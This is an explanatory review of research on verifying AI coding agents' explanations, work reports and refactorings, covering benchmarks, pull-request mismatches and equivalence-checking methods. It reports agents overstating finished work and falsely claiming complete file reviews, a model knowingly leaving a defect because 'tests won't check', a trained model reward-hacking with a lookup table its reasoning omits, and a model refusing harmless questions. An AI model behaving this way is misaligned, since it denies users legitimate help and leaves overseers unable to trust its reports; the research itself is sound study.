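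One newcomer's question is how a command typed in another terminal reaches the running kitty program, which is itself a terminal. *Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?* (Siegel, 2026) says that answering it requires tracing messages through both C and Python code, then running the program to confirm the path.

Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA* tests agents on questions about a project. The agent works in a copy of the project that it can build and run, but it fails automatically if it leaves any change in the code. Experts wrote a checklist for each question, averaging 12.3 points according to the leaderboard and 10.5 according to the paper. The points can be claims the answer must make or must not make, and an answer passes only if it gets every point right.

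Running the system matters because many questions are about what happened in a particular case, and the code shows only what could happen. In one task, a user of the load-testing program k6 sees connection times of exactly zero after the first request and suspects a measurement bug. A correct answer explains that later requests reuse the first connection, so there is no connection time to measure. It also has to reject several of the user's other suspicions, including a supposed fault on Windows that comes from the limits of the system's clock.

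Raghavendra and colleagues describe a task about SimpleLogin, which forwards email through alias addresses. Replies sometimes reached the wrong user because the database let two contacts share one reply address, and the program took the first match. To answer fully, a model had to show this fault, trace several replies to the same address that reached different users, and observe what happens to a reply that matches no contact.

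GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same address and recorded where four test replies went. It failed because it never tried a reply without a match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but traced only one reply, and met 67% of the points. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the code without reproducing the fault and met 33%.

GPT-5.4's explanation of the misrouted replies was correct, and a developer who only wanted to fix them could have used it. The pass rate therefore measures completeness as well as truth, and a failed answer isn't necessarily a false one. Raghavendra and colleagues' leaderboard showed these scores in early December 2026:

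| Model | Agent framework | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 47.0% |

The margin of error is about five points either way, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The best scores were still in the low 40s in May 2026 (Siegel, 2026, *SWE Atlas is Complete*). Refusals lowered some of the scores. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 39.0%, partly because harmless questions triggered its security filters and each refusal counted as a failure.

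GPT models tended to run experiments but leave parts of the question unanswered. 46% of the points that Claude models missed lacked evidence from a run, because the models explained the code without executing it. This analysis covers models from spring 2026, and newer ones may fail differently.

### Whether a right explanation goes with a right patch

A reasoning model writes out claims about the code and the task before it edits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, examined these claims in 400 attempts by four open models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A language model split the reasoning into 76,537 claims, and an agent checked each one against the original code, the task description and library documentation, without seeing the patch or the test results.

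| What the claim is about | Share of claims | Contradicted by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| Whether a proposed fix will work | 22.0% | 14.7% |

The researchers checked a sample of the contradicted claims by hand and found that 86.3% were false. They therefore estimate that at least 9.6% of all claims are false. About one in nine false claims referred to the wrong thing or to something that doesn't exist. More often, the model named a real function but misstated what it does.

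In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to the settings for a Redis database and claimed that the program would call it when loading them. The loader validates only the top-level sections, so the method never ran. Looking up the names would not have exposed the mistake, since the loader, the settings and the method all exist.

False claims were almost as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. Of the 212 attempts that solved their task, 205 contained at least one. Sometimes the agent discovered the mistake later, and sometimes the patch didn't depend on it. Counting mistakes in an explanation is therefore a poor way to predict whether the patch is right.

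Of the 188 failed patches, 127 had a defect that the researchers could trace to a specific false claim. They replayed these attempts up to the moment before submission, corrected one claim and asked the agent to revise its patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of the replays, usually with a small edit, but solved the whole task in only 11.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects. The replay does not fully support this conclusion, because a correction also tells the agent where to look. It would help to compare the results with replays in which the agent receives an equally specific hint about a defect that no false claim explains. SWE-bench Pro also has faulty tests, though the researchers worked out by hand what each failed patch lacked.

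A wrong explanation can accompany a better result. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), agents repaired bugs better when they received a diagnosis in the form of a chain of causes, even though about half of the sampled diagnoses named no cause near the fault. The researchers conclude that the diagnoses help in some way other than by pointing at the cause.

*RACE-Bench* (2026) compares agents' plans for adding features with the reasoning behind the developers' own solutions. Plans for patches that failed the tests covered 35.7% less of the developers' reasoning than plans for successful patches, and included almost twice as much reasoning that the developers hadn't needed. Some correct patches followed an entirely different plan, so unfamiliar reasoning alone isn't a good reason to reject an edit.

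A better test is to make the explanation specific enough to fail. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) breaks the explanation of a bug into three conditions. For the accountant's discount bug in the billing project, with a price of 100, a tax of 20 and a 10% discount, they would be:

| Condition | In the billing project |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers the bug | an invoice with both tax and a discount |
| Wrong state inside the program | `owed` is 120 when the discount should use 100 |
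| Visible symptom | the discount is 12 instead of 10 |

Anyone can run the program and check each row. If `owed` turned out to be 100, the explanation would be wrong, even if it sounded plausible. This check works for a bug because the explanation predicts a particular value. The claim that a rename is complete covers every file, so one run can disprove it but not confirm it.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

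On GitHub, the agent's justification is usually the description of its pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 descriptions by five agents with the changes they described. They calculated

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The first part of the score, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, really changed. The third compares the description's wording with the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch. Of all the pull requests, 406 (1.7%) fell below that threshold, including 54 of the 1,553 refactorings (3.5%).

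The true share is probably higher, because the score caught only 54.8% of the misleading descriptions among 600 pull requests that two researchers labelled by hand. It also can't detect the mistake in the billing example, because "Updated all references" is a suitable length for a small rename, mentions no missing file type and sounds like a refactoring. The description would score close to 1 even if the agent had missed a call.

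The researchers then read 432 descriptions that matched the change only partly or not at all. The most common fault (45.4%) was describing changes the agent hadn't made. In refactorings, the most common fault was leaving out significant changes (40.5%). This fits Horikawa and colleagues' finding that more than a third of agents' refactorings are in commits whose messages don't mention them.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Many of the mismatched ones may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of GitHub Copilot's mismatched pull requests.

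A description can match the change and still give weak reasons for it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares 1,129 pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all meant to make programs faster. Both groups reported some validation about equally often (82.3% and 80.6%). Among the pull requests that did, 51.4% of the agents' relied mainly on reasoning about the code, compared with 39.3% of those by people, who more often measured the speed.

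Automated checks of pull request descriptions also need to be verified. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a tool that looks for evidence behind the claims in a pull request. In an audit of the tool's explanations, 21 of 77 statements that a pull request had added no test were about changes that included a test file.

### What agents report having done

Checking each statement against the agent's log gives a much higher error rate than Gong and colleagues' score. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

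A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established, so some unfaithful claims may have been true by luck. The conversations come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the rate of unfaithful claims may differ in companies.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent updated a form so that users could pick a domain from a list, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. A build would also succeed after a rename that missed the template.

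Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

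In 100 runs on review tasks, Claude Opus 5 read every file in 39. In the other 61, it admitted 25 times that it hadn't read everything and falsely claimed a complete review 36 times. Agents that made this false claim missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. An agent could make a similar claim after a rename, such as "I checked all the other files."

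A second model can catch many such claims if it receives the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports with the matching logs. When they asked only whether the report contained unfaithful claims, the model found 59.7% of them. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses the same model but tells it what kinds of error to look for. It found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. A check like this can't recover anything the log leaves out, including the agent's reason for an edit.

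### Whether the stated reason drove the edit

Wang and colleagues found no false claim behind the defect in 61 of the 188 failed attempts they studied. Some of the defective edits never came up in the reasoning, and others contradicted it. In one refactoring, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to move several functions to a new file, and its reasoning listed `solr_update` among them. The agent deleted the function from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it there.

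A model's reasoning can also reveal a motive that its final message would not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an assignment that caused a side effect in other code, reasoning that "tests won't check", and its patch passed. A reviewer who saw only the patch and the test results would not have known that the agent left the defect in deliberately.

Training can remove such admissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for passing tests that it could see. The model often copied the expected answers into a lookup table instead of solving the problem, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. Three modified training methods made the reasoning mention the table more often, but didn't necessarily stop the model from using one. The experiment used a small model on programming exercises, so current agents could leave such shortcuts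 out of their reasoning at a quite different rate.

Most commercial models don't show their full reasoning, so Wang and colleagues used only open models. With a commercial model, a reviewer usually sees a summary or the closing message, and has to rely on evidence that holds regardless of why the agent made the edit.

### What to ask for after the `Invoice.total()` rename

For the billing project, a reviewer could ask for four pieces of evidence.

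| Evidence | What it should show | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list | the declaration, the override and six calls, all changed | the language server |
| Text matches left unchanged | four lines, each of which refers to `Cart.total()` | text search finds them, and the language server resolves them |
| Matches outside the reference list | the comment and `invoice.total` in the HTML template | text search finds them, and the model or a person judges them |
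| Test run | the exact command, its result and the version tested, including a test that opens the invoice page | the agent program's log |

The agent should wait until the server has finished indexing and request the reference list before the edit, because afterwards searching for the old name will no longer find these places. A short script can then compare the list with the diff. The diff should include all eight listed places, plus the comment and the template line. The reviewer can concentrate on those last two, since they are the only edits that the list doesn't justify.

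For the four cart lines, the agent can use the language server to look up which symbol each name refers to and include the result in the description. The reason for leaving those lines unchanged then comes from the language's rules instead of the model's judgement. The server can't resolve `invoice.total` in the template, so someone has to work out what `invoice` means there and open the page to check.

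Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version it concerns, the conditions of each check and anything still unverified. A description along those lines might look like this:

```text
Renames Invoice.total() to amountDue().

Changed: 10 places. The language server listed 8 (attached).
  The other 2 are the comment above the method and
  invoice.total in the HTML template.
Left unchanged: 4 matches for "total", all Cart.total().
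Checked on this commit: the project compiles, the tests pass,
  and the invoice page shows the right amount for a test invoice.
Not checked: other repositories that use the billing code.
```

A program could fill in most of this from the server's replies and the log, so the model would have fewer facts to misreport. The last line has to come from someone who knows that other projects use the billing code.

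## How to check that behaviour was preserved

According to the sample description of the `Invoice.total()` rename, the project compiles and the tests pass. Both can be true even if the rename breaks the HTML template. The table lists other checks developers can use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Example of a fault it catches | Example of a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | a missing bracket | a call to a method that doesn't exist |
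| Compiling and type checking | a call on an invoice that still says `total()` | a calculation that reads the wrong variable |
| Existing tests | a wrong result in a case that a test covers | a page that no test opens |
| Generated tests that compare both versions | a wrong result on an input nobody thought of | a fault that only a very rare input triggers |
| Structural rules | a deleted public method | a wrong formula in a method that keeps its outline |
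| A model as judge | a call that now reaches a different method | a fault that depends on code outside the prompt |
| Formal proof | any difference, on every input the theorem covers | anything the theorem leaves out |

The order is loosest for structural rules and model judgements, which often raise alarms about correct changes.

### What counts as the same behaviour

Gheyi and colleagues define behaviour as what other code can observe when it uses the program. Behaviour is unchanged if the public methods that appear in both the old and new versions return the same values, print the same output, throw the same exceptions and leave the same visible state. A new version that doesn't compile counts as a change in behaviour.

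This definition leaves out how the code works inside, as it should for a refactoring, but it also leaves out renamed public methods. If `total()` becomes `amountDue()`, the two versions no longer share that method, so the rename could break a program in another repository without counting as a change in behaviour. Anyone checking a rename has to look for such callers separately.

### Why no tool can decide every case

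Ideally, a tool would take any two programs and always say correctly whether they behave alike. No such tool can exist. Suppose someone had written one as a Python function, `same(f, g)`, which returns `True` if the functions `f` and `g` behave alike and `False` otherwise. Someone else could then write this:

```python
def zero():
    return 0

def contrary():
    if same(contrary, zero):
        return 1
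    return 0
```

Suppose `same` checks whether two functions behave identically, and `zero` always returns 0. The function `contrary` calls `same` on itself and `zero`, then returns 1 if the result is `True` and 0 if it is `False`. If `same` returns `True`, `contrary` returns 1, so the functions differ and the answer was wrong. If `same` returns `False`, both functions return 0, so the answer was also wrong. If `same` never finishes, it gives no answer. Every checker must therefore be wrong sometimes, leave some cases open or accept only certain programs.

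Trying every input is impractical. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, far more than any computer could test.

It is still easy to decide whether many pairs of programs behave the same. A refactoring engine mostly deals with easy pairs, because it makes a known kind of change and can refuse to make it when a precondition fails. A model can rewrite code in any way, so the old and new versions may be much harder to compare.

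### Parsing, compiling and type checking

A parser checks only grammar. A Java compiler also resolves names and checks types, so it finds any method call on an invoice that an agent forgot to rename. It would expose nearly half of the refactoring engine bugs that Wang and colleagues collected.

If an agent renames `total()` but not an override of it in a subclass, the code may still compile. The compiler rejects the code if the subclass method is marked `@Override`, because that method no longer overrides an inherited one.

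A Python program with a leftover call to `total()` starts normally and fails when it reaches that line. A type checker can find the call before the program runs if it can infer that the variable holds an invoice. Neither a runtime error nor a type checker would reveal the field rename that changed `amount + value` to `amount + amount`, since both versions have valid types.

### Running the existing tests and repairing failures

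Tests run the code and compare its results with expected values. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) measured how often refactorings by models pass such tests. The study sampled 10,000 pairs of a method and a test from ten Java projects, each with at least 1,000 runnable tests. A refactoring passed if the code compiled and the associated tests succeeded.

The median pass rate across projects was 66.1% for StarCoder2, an open model with published training data, and 80.8% for GPT-4o, the best of four models. Showing the models up to five worked examples made no significant difference. These models are from 2024, and current ones probably have higher pass rates.

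One of the researchers then sorted 300 of StarCoder2's failures by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or invented code | 24.3% |
| Incorrect or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% |
| New functionality or variables | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | 11.3% |
| Syntax and structural errors | 9.7% |
| Unhandled edge cases | 9.0% |
| Wrong types | 8.7% |
| Variables out of scope or in conflict | 8.0% |

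An IDE's rename command would probably have avoided most of the renaming failures. A Java compiler would find many of the syntax, type and scope errors without running a test.

The researchers' tool, RefactorAssist, repairs such failures in two stages. The first, which uses no model, restores import lines that the model deleted, adds missing brackets and corrects simple type errors. This stage raised the pass rate of StarCoder2's refactorings from 68.4% to 80.3%.

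The second stage works in rounds:

1. The tool runs the tests and extracts the error messages.
2. It computes the diff between the original and refactored code.
3. A model explains the cause of the failure and suggests a fix.
4. StarCoder2 rewrites the code.
5. The tool compiles the project and runs the tests again.

After one round, 85.1% of the refactorings passed, compared with 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten. Cordeiro and colleagues also tried different combinations of feedback on the 19.7% of refactorings that still failed after the first stage.

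| Feedback given to StarCoder2 | Remaining failures repaired in ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Diff | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o's explanation | 34.6% |
| Diff and error messages | 39.7% |
| Diff, error messages and Llama 3 8B's explanation | 58.1% |
| Diff, error messages and GPT-4o's explanation | 70.8% |
| The same, plus related code from the project | 67.3% |

The best combination raised the overall pass rate to 94.2%. Explanations helped a lot, but some of the gain may come from adding a second, often stronger model. Related code from the project didn't help, even though misunderstood context was the most common cause of failure.

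These rates measure only how often the tests passed. A repair that put the old code back would count as a success, and so would one that changed behaviour the tests don't cover. *RefactorAssist* also covers only refactorings within a single method or class, so the rates provide little evidence about changes across many files.

### Comparing old and new on generated inputs

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) reports that, on average, 21.65% of the refactorings that changed behaviour passed every existing test. The study uses three collections of programming exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. APPS has far more tests per exercise than the other two, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share of the refactorings that changed behaviour.

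The study found these faults by differential fuzzing. A program generates many inputs, runs the old and new code on each one and compares the results. Nobody has to write down the expected results, because the old code's results serve that purpose.

Suppose an agent refactoring `applyDiscount` changes `owed * percentOff / 100` to `owed / 100 * percentOff`. The two are equal in ordinary algebra, but Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. For a price of 12,000 cents and a discount of 10%, both give 1,200 cents. For a price of 12,345 cents and the same discount, the old formula gives 1,234 and the new one gives 1,230.

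A test with round prices would pass. With random prices and whole percentages from 0 to 100, the formulas give different results on about 93% of inputs, so a fuzzer would almost certainly find the fault within a few runs.

A fault that affects a single customer number is much harder to trigger. If the number is a 32-bit integer, a million random guesses have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. Many fuzzers improve their chances by keeping inputs that reach new lines of code and varying them.

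Fuzzing also takes some preparation. The fuzzer has to build `Invoice` objects to test `amountToCharge`, and it has to keep the code from charging real cards. To check the rename, it has to match `amountDue()` in the new version with `total()` in the old one. *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a tool that automates much of the process. Three earlier studies by the same researchers required a lot of manual setup.

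### Rules about the structure of the code

Structural rules compare the text or syntax of two versions of the code without running either. The pattern rules in CodeTaste check whether an agent made the requested change, while the rules in this section look for changes that a refactoring shouldn't make.

*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) applied such rules to 1,350 files that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 produced by refactoring the same 450 Java files. Depending on the model, 86% to 94% of the files kept the original signatures of their public methods, and 92% to 96% kept the original exception handling. The overall score, which the researchers call the complete static preservation proxy, ranged from 82% to 90%.

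Calls that deliberately make a program or test fail, such as `assert`, survived in only 257 of 450 files (57.1%). The "complete" score is much higher, so it evidently leaves this rule out. All three models had the same result although they edited in very different ways, which suggests that the result depends more on the original file than on the model's changes. The researchers say that their checks don't prove equivalence.

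In October 2026, the same researchers, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, published a larger study, *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, on how refactoring one file might affect the rest of a project. They had five models each refactor 150 files from 15 Java projects, once with a single prompt and once with a series of agents. Of the 1,500 attempts, 1,455 produced a complete file.

| Result | Files | Share |
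|---|---|---|
| High contract or dependency risk | 1,365 | 93.8% |
| At least one detected broken caller | 106 | 7.3% |
| Failed the behavioural-equivalence indicator | 290 | 19.9% |
| Low risk | 8 | 0.5% |

"Contract" here means what a file offers to other code, such as its public methods. A file received the high-risk flag if, for example, a public method's signature changed or disappeared. It also received the flag for five or more dependency changes, counting imports and types added or removed and the change in the number of files it depends on. Replacing one general import with five specific ones counts as six changes, so the file receives the flag even if the program behaves the same.

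The equivalence indicator is also a structural rule. It checks for changes to conditions, exception handling and certain calls, but a correct refactoring can include such changes too.

Running the project's own tests is one way to check the flag. Waseem and colleagues got conclusive test results for 65 of the refactored files. Sixty passed, including 50 with the high-risk flag. Even if all five files that failed had the flag, at most 5 of 55 flagged files with a conclusive result failed, or 9%. The flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a file, and the 93.8% isn't a failure rate.

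The 65 files aren't a random sample, because the researchers had usable tests for only some of the files from the agent series and none of the files from the single prompts. Passing tests may also miss faults. So 9% isn't a reliable failure rate either.

Flagging nearly every file saves a reviewer little work. Whether a file is flagged also seems to depend mostly on the original file. With the single prompt, 108 files had results from all five models, and the same 99 were flagged for every model. Among files with recorded reasons, raising the dependency threshold from 5 to 20 lowered the share flagged only from 93.8% to 82.6%.

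Broken callers are a more specific warning. They were more common for files whose methods other code uses heavily. One refactoring of a file in Guava, a Java library, appeared to break 42 callers. But the researchers found callers by matching text patterns and never compiled the projects. Compiling them would have shown which of the 106 cases were real and might have revealed others.

### Asking a model whether two versions agree

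In a May 2026 study, Gheyi and colleagues tested how well language models judge whether a refactoring is correct. They collected 226 bugs from Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans, each recorded as a small program before and after the faulty refactoring. In 185 cases the new version doesn't compile, and in 41 it compiles but behaves differently. For each of those 41, they wrote a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one.

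The model received both versions of the code and had to classify the refactoring as correct, causing a compile error or changing behaviour. If it answered "behaviour change", it also had to write a test, and the answer counted only if that test ran on both versions and gave different outcomes. For the Push Down Method bug in Eclipse, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that expects `new C().m()` to return 10. The test fails on the new version, which returns 20.

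| Model | Compile errors found (185) | Behaviour changes found (41) | All (226) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.2% | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.1% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.8% | 92.7% | 80.5% |

The behaviour-change column is the most useful, because a compiler finds compile errors more reliably than a language model does. Every refactoring in this set is faulty, so a judge that always answered "compile error" would have scored 81.9% overall, more than GPT-OSS-20B, without finding any of the behaviour changes.

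To see how often models raise false alarms, the researchers also gave them 50 correct refactorings. GPT-5.4 rejected two and GPT-OSS-20B rejected seven. In both of its mistakes, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that read a field by reflection, which the researchers' definition of behaviour doesn't cover.

Even with only two false alarms in 50 correct refactorings, most of a judge's alarms can be false if few refactorings change behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refactorings do. A judge that detects 92.7% of faulty refactorings and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones would flag about 19 faulty ones and 39 correct ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. With only 50 correct examples, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%.

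GPT-5.4's results also depended on its settings. It found 92.7% of the behaviour changes with the defaults, but only 58.5% with the randomness of its output set to zero. Asking it again sometimes helped, since it gave a right answer for 97.3% of all the bugs in at least one of five runs.

Other mistakes recurred across runs. In one NetBeans bug, the new code contains `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`, which doesn't compile because the expression in parentheses is a primitive `int`, and Java primitives have no methods. GPT-5.4 accepted this code all five times.

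The reports are public, and some date from 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers added unused variables, comments and similar clutter to the old versions, and the scores barely changed. As they point out, a model could still recognise a familiar bug after such small changes.

The programs were also short, averaging 11 lines. To test GPT-5.4 on real projects, the researchers gave it only the diffs of 44 refactorings they had made with IntelliJ IDEA. It answered "unknown" for 18, usually because the diff didn't show other callers or subclasses. It judged 24 correct and two faulty, but the researchers couldn't confirm either fault. An agent that can search the whole project could look up the missing code, but this experiment didn't test one.

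Models have quickly become better at judging whether a refactoring preserved behaviour. In a 2025 study, Gheyi and colleagues found that the best model, o3-mini-high, caught 84.3% of 70 faulty refactorings in Java and Python. Those refactorings are a different set from the 226 bugs, so the figures are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.4 can check all 226 bugs for about $0.79.

### Proving that two versions agree

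A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program can check step by step. Someone states a theorem about the code in a language such as Lean, and then a person or a model writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because their mistakes do no harm. If a model writes a false proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Proving code correct has long taken too much work for most software. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as rare in production, although models were speeding up verification. Yao adds that recent benchmarks test whether models can turn a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, into code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification.

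Such a proof establishes a property of one version, so two versions can both have the property and still behave differently. For the discount formulas, a useful property would be that the discount is never negative and never larger than the price. Both `owed * percentOff / 100` and `owed / 100 * percentOff` have this property for any percentage from 0 to 100, as long as nothing overflows, yet they give 1,234 and 1,230 cents for the same purchase. Likewise, a library could be proved never to crash both before and after a refactoring that makes it return wrong results.

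To show that a refactoring preserved behaviour, the theorem has to mention both versions. For the extraction of `applyDiscount`, it could look like this in Lean:

```lean
def dueBefore (owed percentOff : Nat) : Nat :=
  owed - owed * percentOff / 100

def applyDiscount (owed percentOff : Nat) : Nat :=
  owed - owed * percentOff / 100

def dueAfter (owed percentOff : Nat) : Nat :=
  applyDiscount owed percentOff

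theorem same (owed percentOff : Nat) :
    dueBefore owed percentOff = dueAfter owed percentOff := rfl
```

The last line is a theorem that the two functions agree for every price and percentage. Its proof is the single word `rfl`, which makes Lean replace each name with its definition and check that both sides are identical. If `applyDiscount` used the formula that divides first, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any attempted proof.

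A proof that the original and changed code behave the same only has to cover that one pair of programs, so it can work even though no tool can decide every case. For a harder pair, a model might search for a proof and never find one, which would leave the question open.

An equivalence proof uses the old version of the code as its specification, including any bugs, so nobody has to write a separate one. But the proof covers only what the author has put into Lean. The numbers in this example have no upper limit, whereas a Java `long` wraps around when a value gets too large. Both versions of the calculation would wrap around in the same way, but the theorem doesn't show that.

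For the rename, someone would also have to describe in Lean how the template library looks up `invoice.total` by name. Otherwise, a proof that `total()` and `amountDue()` return the same amount would be valid even though the invoice page no longer works.

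## Models that call refactoring engines or write transformation programs

A reviewer has less to check when a model doesn't write every edit itself. Researchers and companies have combined models with rule-based programs in three main ways.

| Combination | What the model does | What the rule-based program does |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses, engine edits | picks the code to change, the new name or the destination | checks preconditions and makes the edits |
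| Model edits, engine repeats | rewrites the code freely | detects the refactorings in the result and performs them on the original code |
| Model writes a codemod | writes a small program that rewrites code | applies that program wherever it matches |

### The model chooses and the IDE edits

Extract Method suits this division of labour. An IDE can perform the extraction, but it doesn't know which lines belong together. Pomian, Bellur and colleagues (2024), in *Together We Go Further*, describe EM-Assist, a plug-in for IntelliJ IDEA that works in six steps:

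1. It sends a long method to a language model several times and collects the line ranges that the model suggests extracting.
2. It discards suggestions that fail the IDE's preconditions, such as those that would need two return values.
3. It discards suggestions that are useless, such as extracting a single line or the whole method.
4. It lengthens or shortens the remaining ranges by following the flow of data.
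5. It ranks the suggestions and shows the developer the best few.
6. The developer picks one, and the IDE performs the extraction.

One test case came from the Neo4j database, whose developers had extracted two lines that create an empty array. Older static analysis tools suggested a longer range because later lines used the same variable. GPT-3.5 made nine suggestions, including the developers' choice. Three were impossible, including one that started inside a loop and ended after it, and another three were useless.

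Pomian and colleagues tested EM-Assist on 1,752 method extractions that developers had made in open-source projects. The models made about 27 suggestions per method, of which 57.4% were invalid and 18.9% useless, leaving about six worth considering. After filtering and ranking, EM-Assist suggested the developers' extraction in 53.4% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the best older tool. Current models are much stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

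Moving a method is harder because the model also has to choose a destination. In *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one class at a time and asked which methods to move and where. They sorted its 2,016 suggestions by whether an IDE could carry them out.

| Suggestion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
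| The destination class doesn't exist | 793 | 39.3% |
| The move would break the code | 443 | 22.0% |
| The method can't move alone, for example because it only reads a field | 371 | 18.4% |
| Valid | 409 | 20.3% |

Some of the nonexistent classes that GPT-4o suggested may have been reasonable proposals for new ones, but an IDE's Move Method command needs an existing destination. GPT-4o was given only one class, so an agent that can search the project would probably invent fewer destinations.

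MM-Assist, a plug-in by Batole and colleagues, uses the IDE to narrow the options before the model chooses. It first removes methods that can't be moved on their own, then compares vectors to find methods that fit poorly in their class. The model ranks the remaining methods. For each one, the plug-in lists the classes to which the IDE could move it, and the model picks from the 10 to 12 that match best. The developer sees at most three suggestions per class, and the IDE performs the chosen move and updates the calls.

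The IDE can move an ordinary method only to the class of one of its parameters or of a field in its current class. In the billing project, `amountToCharge` could move to `Invoice` because it takes an invoice as a parameter. `applyDiscount` takes only two numbers, so MM-Assist wouldn't offer `Invoice` unless the current class had a field of that type. Without such a field, someone would have to change the method's parameters before moving it there.

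The researchers tested MM-Assist on 210 moves that developers had made in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. A static method belongs to a class rather than to an object, so it can move to almost any class. In the table, small classes have fewer than 15 methods. The last two columns show how often the first three suggestions included the developers' move.

| Type of move | Moves | GPT-4o alone | MM-Assist |
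|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, small class | 38 | 58% | 80% |
| Ordinary method, large class | 70 | 8% | 36% |
| Static method, small class | 40 | 4% | 18% |
| Static method, large class | 62 | 1% | 15% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% applies only to the first row. Over all 210 moves, the average is about 34% for MM-Assist and 14% for GPT-4o alone. For ordinary methods in small classes, GPT-4o alone already found the right method to move in 83% of cases, so much of MM-Assist's improvement there comes from choosing better destination classes.

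In a separate trial, 30 students, most with industry experience, used MM-Assist on their own projects for a week. They rated at least one suggestion positively for 290 of 350 classes and applied 216 moves. The preconditions made the suggested moves safe to apply, but the students rejected many of them.

Bellur and colleagues' CoRenameAgent divides the work in the same way for renames.

### Refactoring commands in current agents

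Several products now give agents access to refactoring commands, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model still decides what to change, but it makes one request instead of writing each edit.

| Product | What the agent can look up | What the engine can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a language server | definitions, references, type errors | nothing |
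| OpenCode with a language server | definitions, references, type errors | nothing |
| gopls, Go's language server | references, among other things | symbol names |
| Kiro | definitions, references | symbol names, file locations |
| JetBrains MCP server | the IDE's navigation | the IDE's refactorings that the server exposes |
| Serena with language servers | symbols, references, errors | symbol names, whole symbols, safe deletion |
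| Serena with its paid JetBrains plug-in | the same, plus type hierarchies and libraries | also moves, inlining, file and folder names |

Thoughtworks' *Code intelligence as agentic tooling* (2026) lists Claude Code and OpenCode among the agents that connect to local language servers. In both, the language server helps the agent find code and notice errors, but the agent writes the edits as text.

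Kiro's *Refactoring made right* describes a rename tool that uses the same VS Code functions as the editor's F2 key. A second tool moves files and updates the imports that refer to them. JavaScript and TypeScript work without extra software, while Python, Java and Go need an extension.

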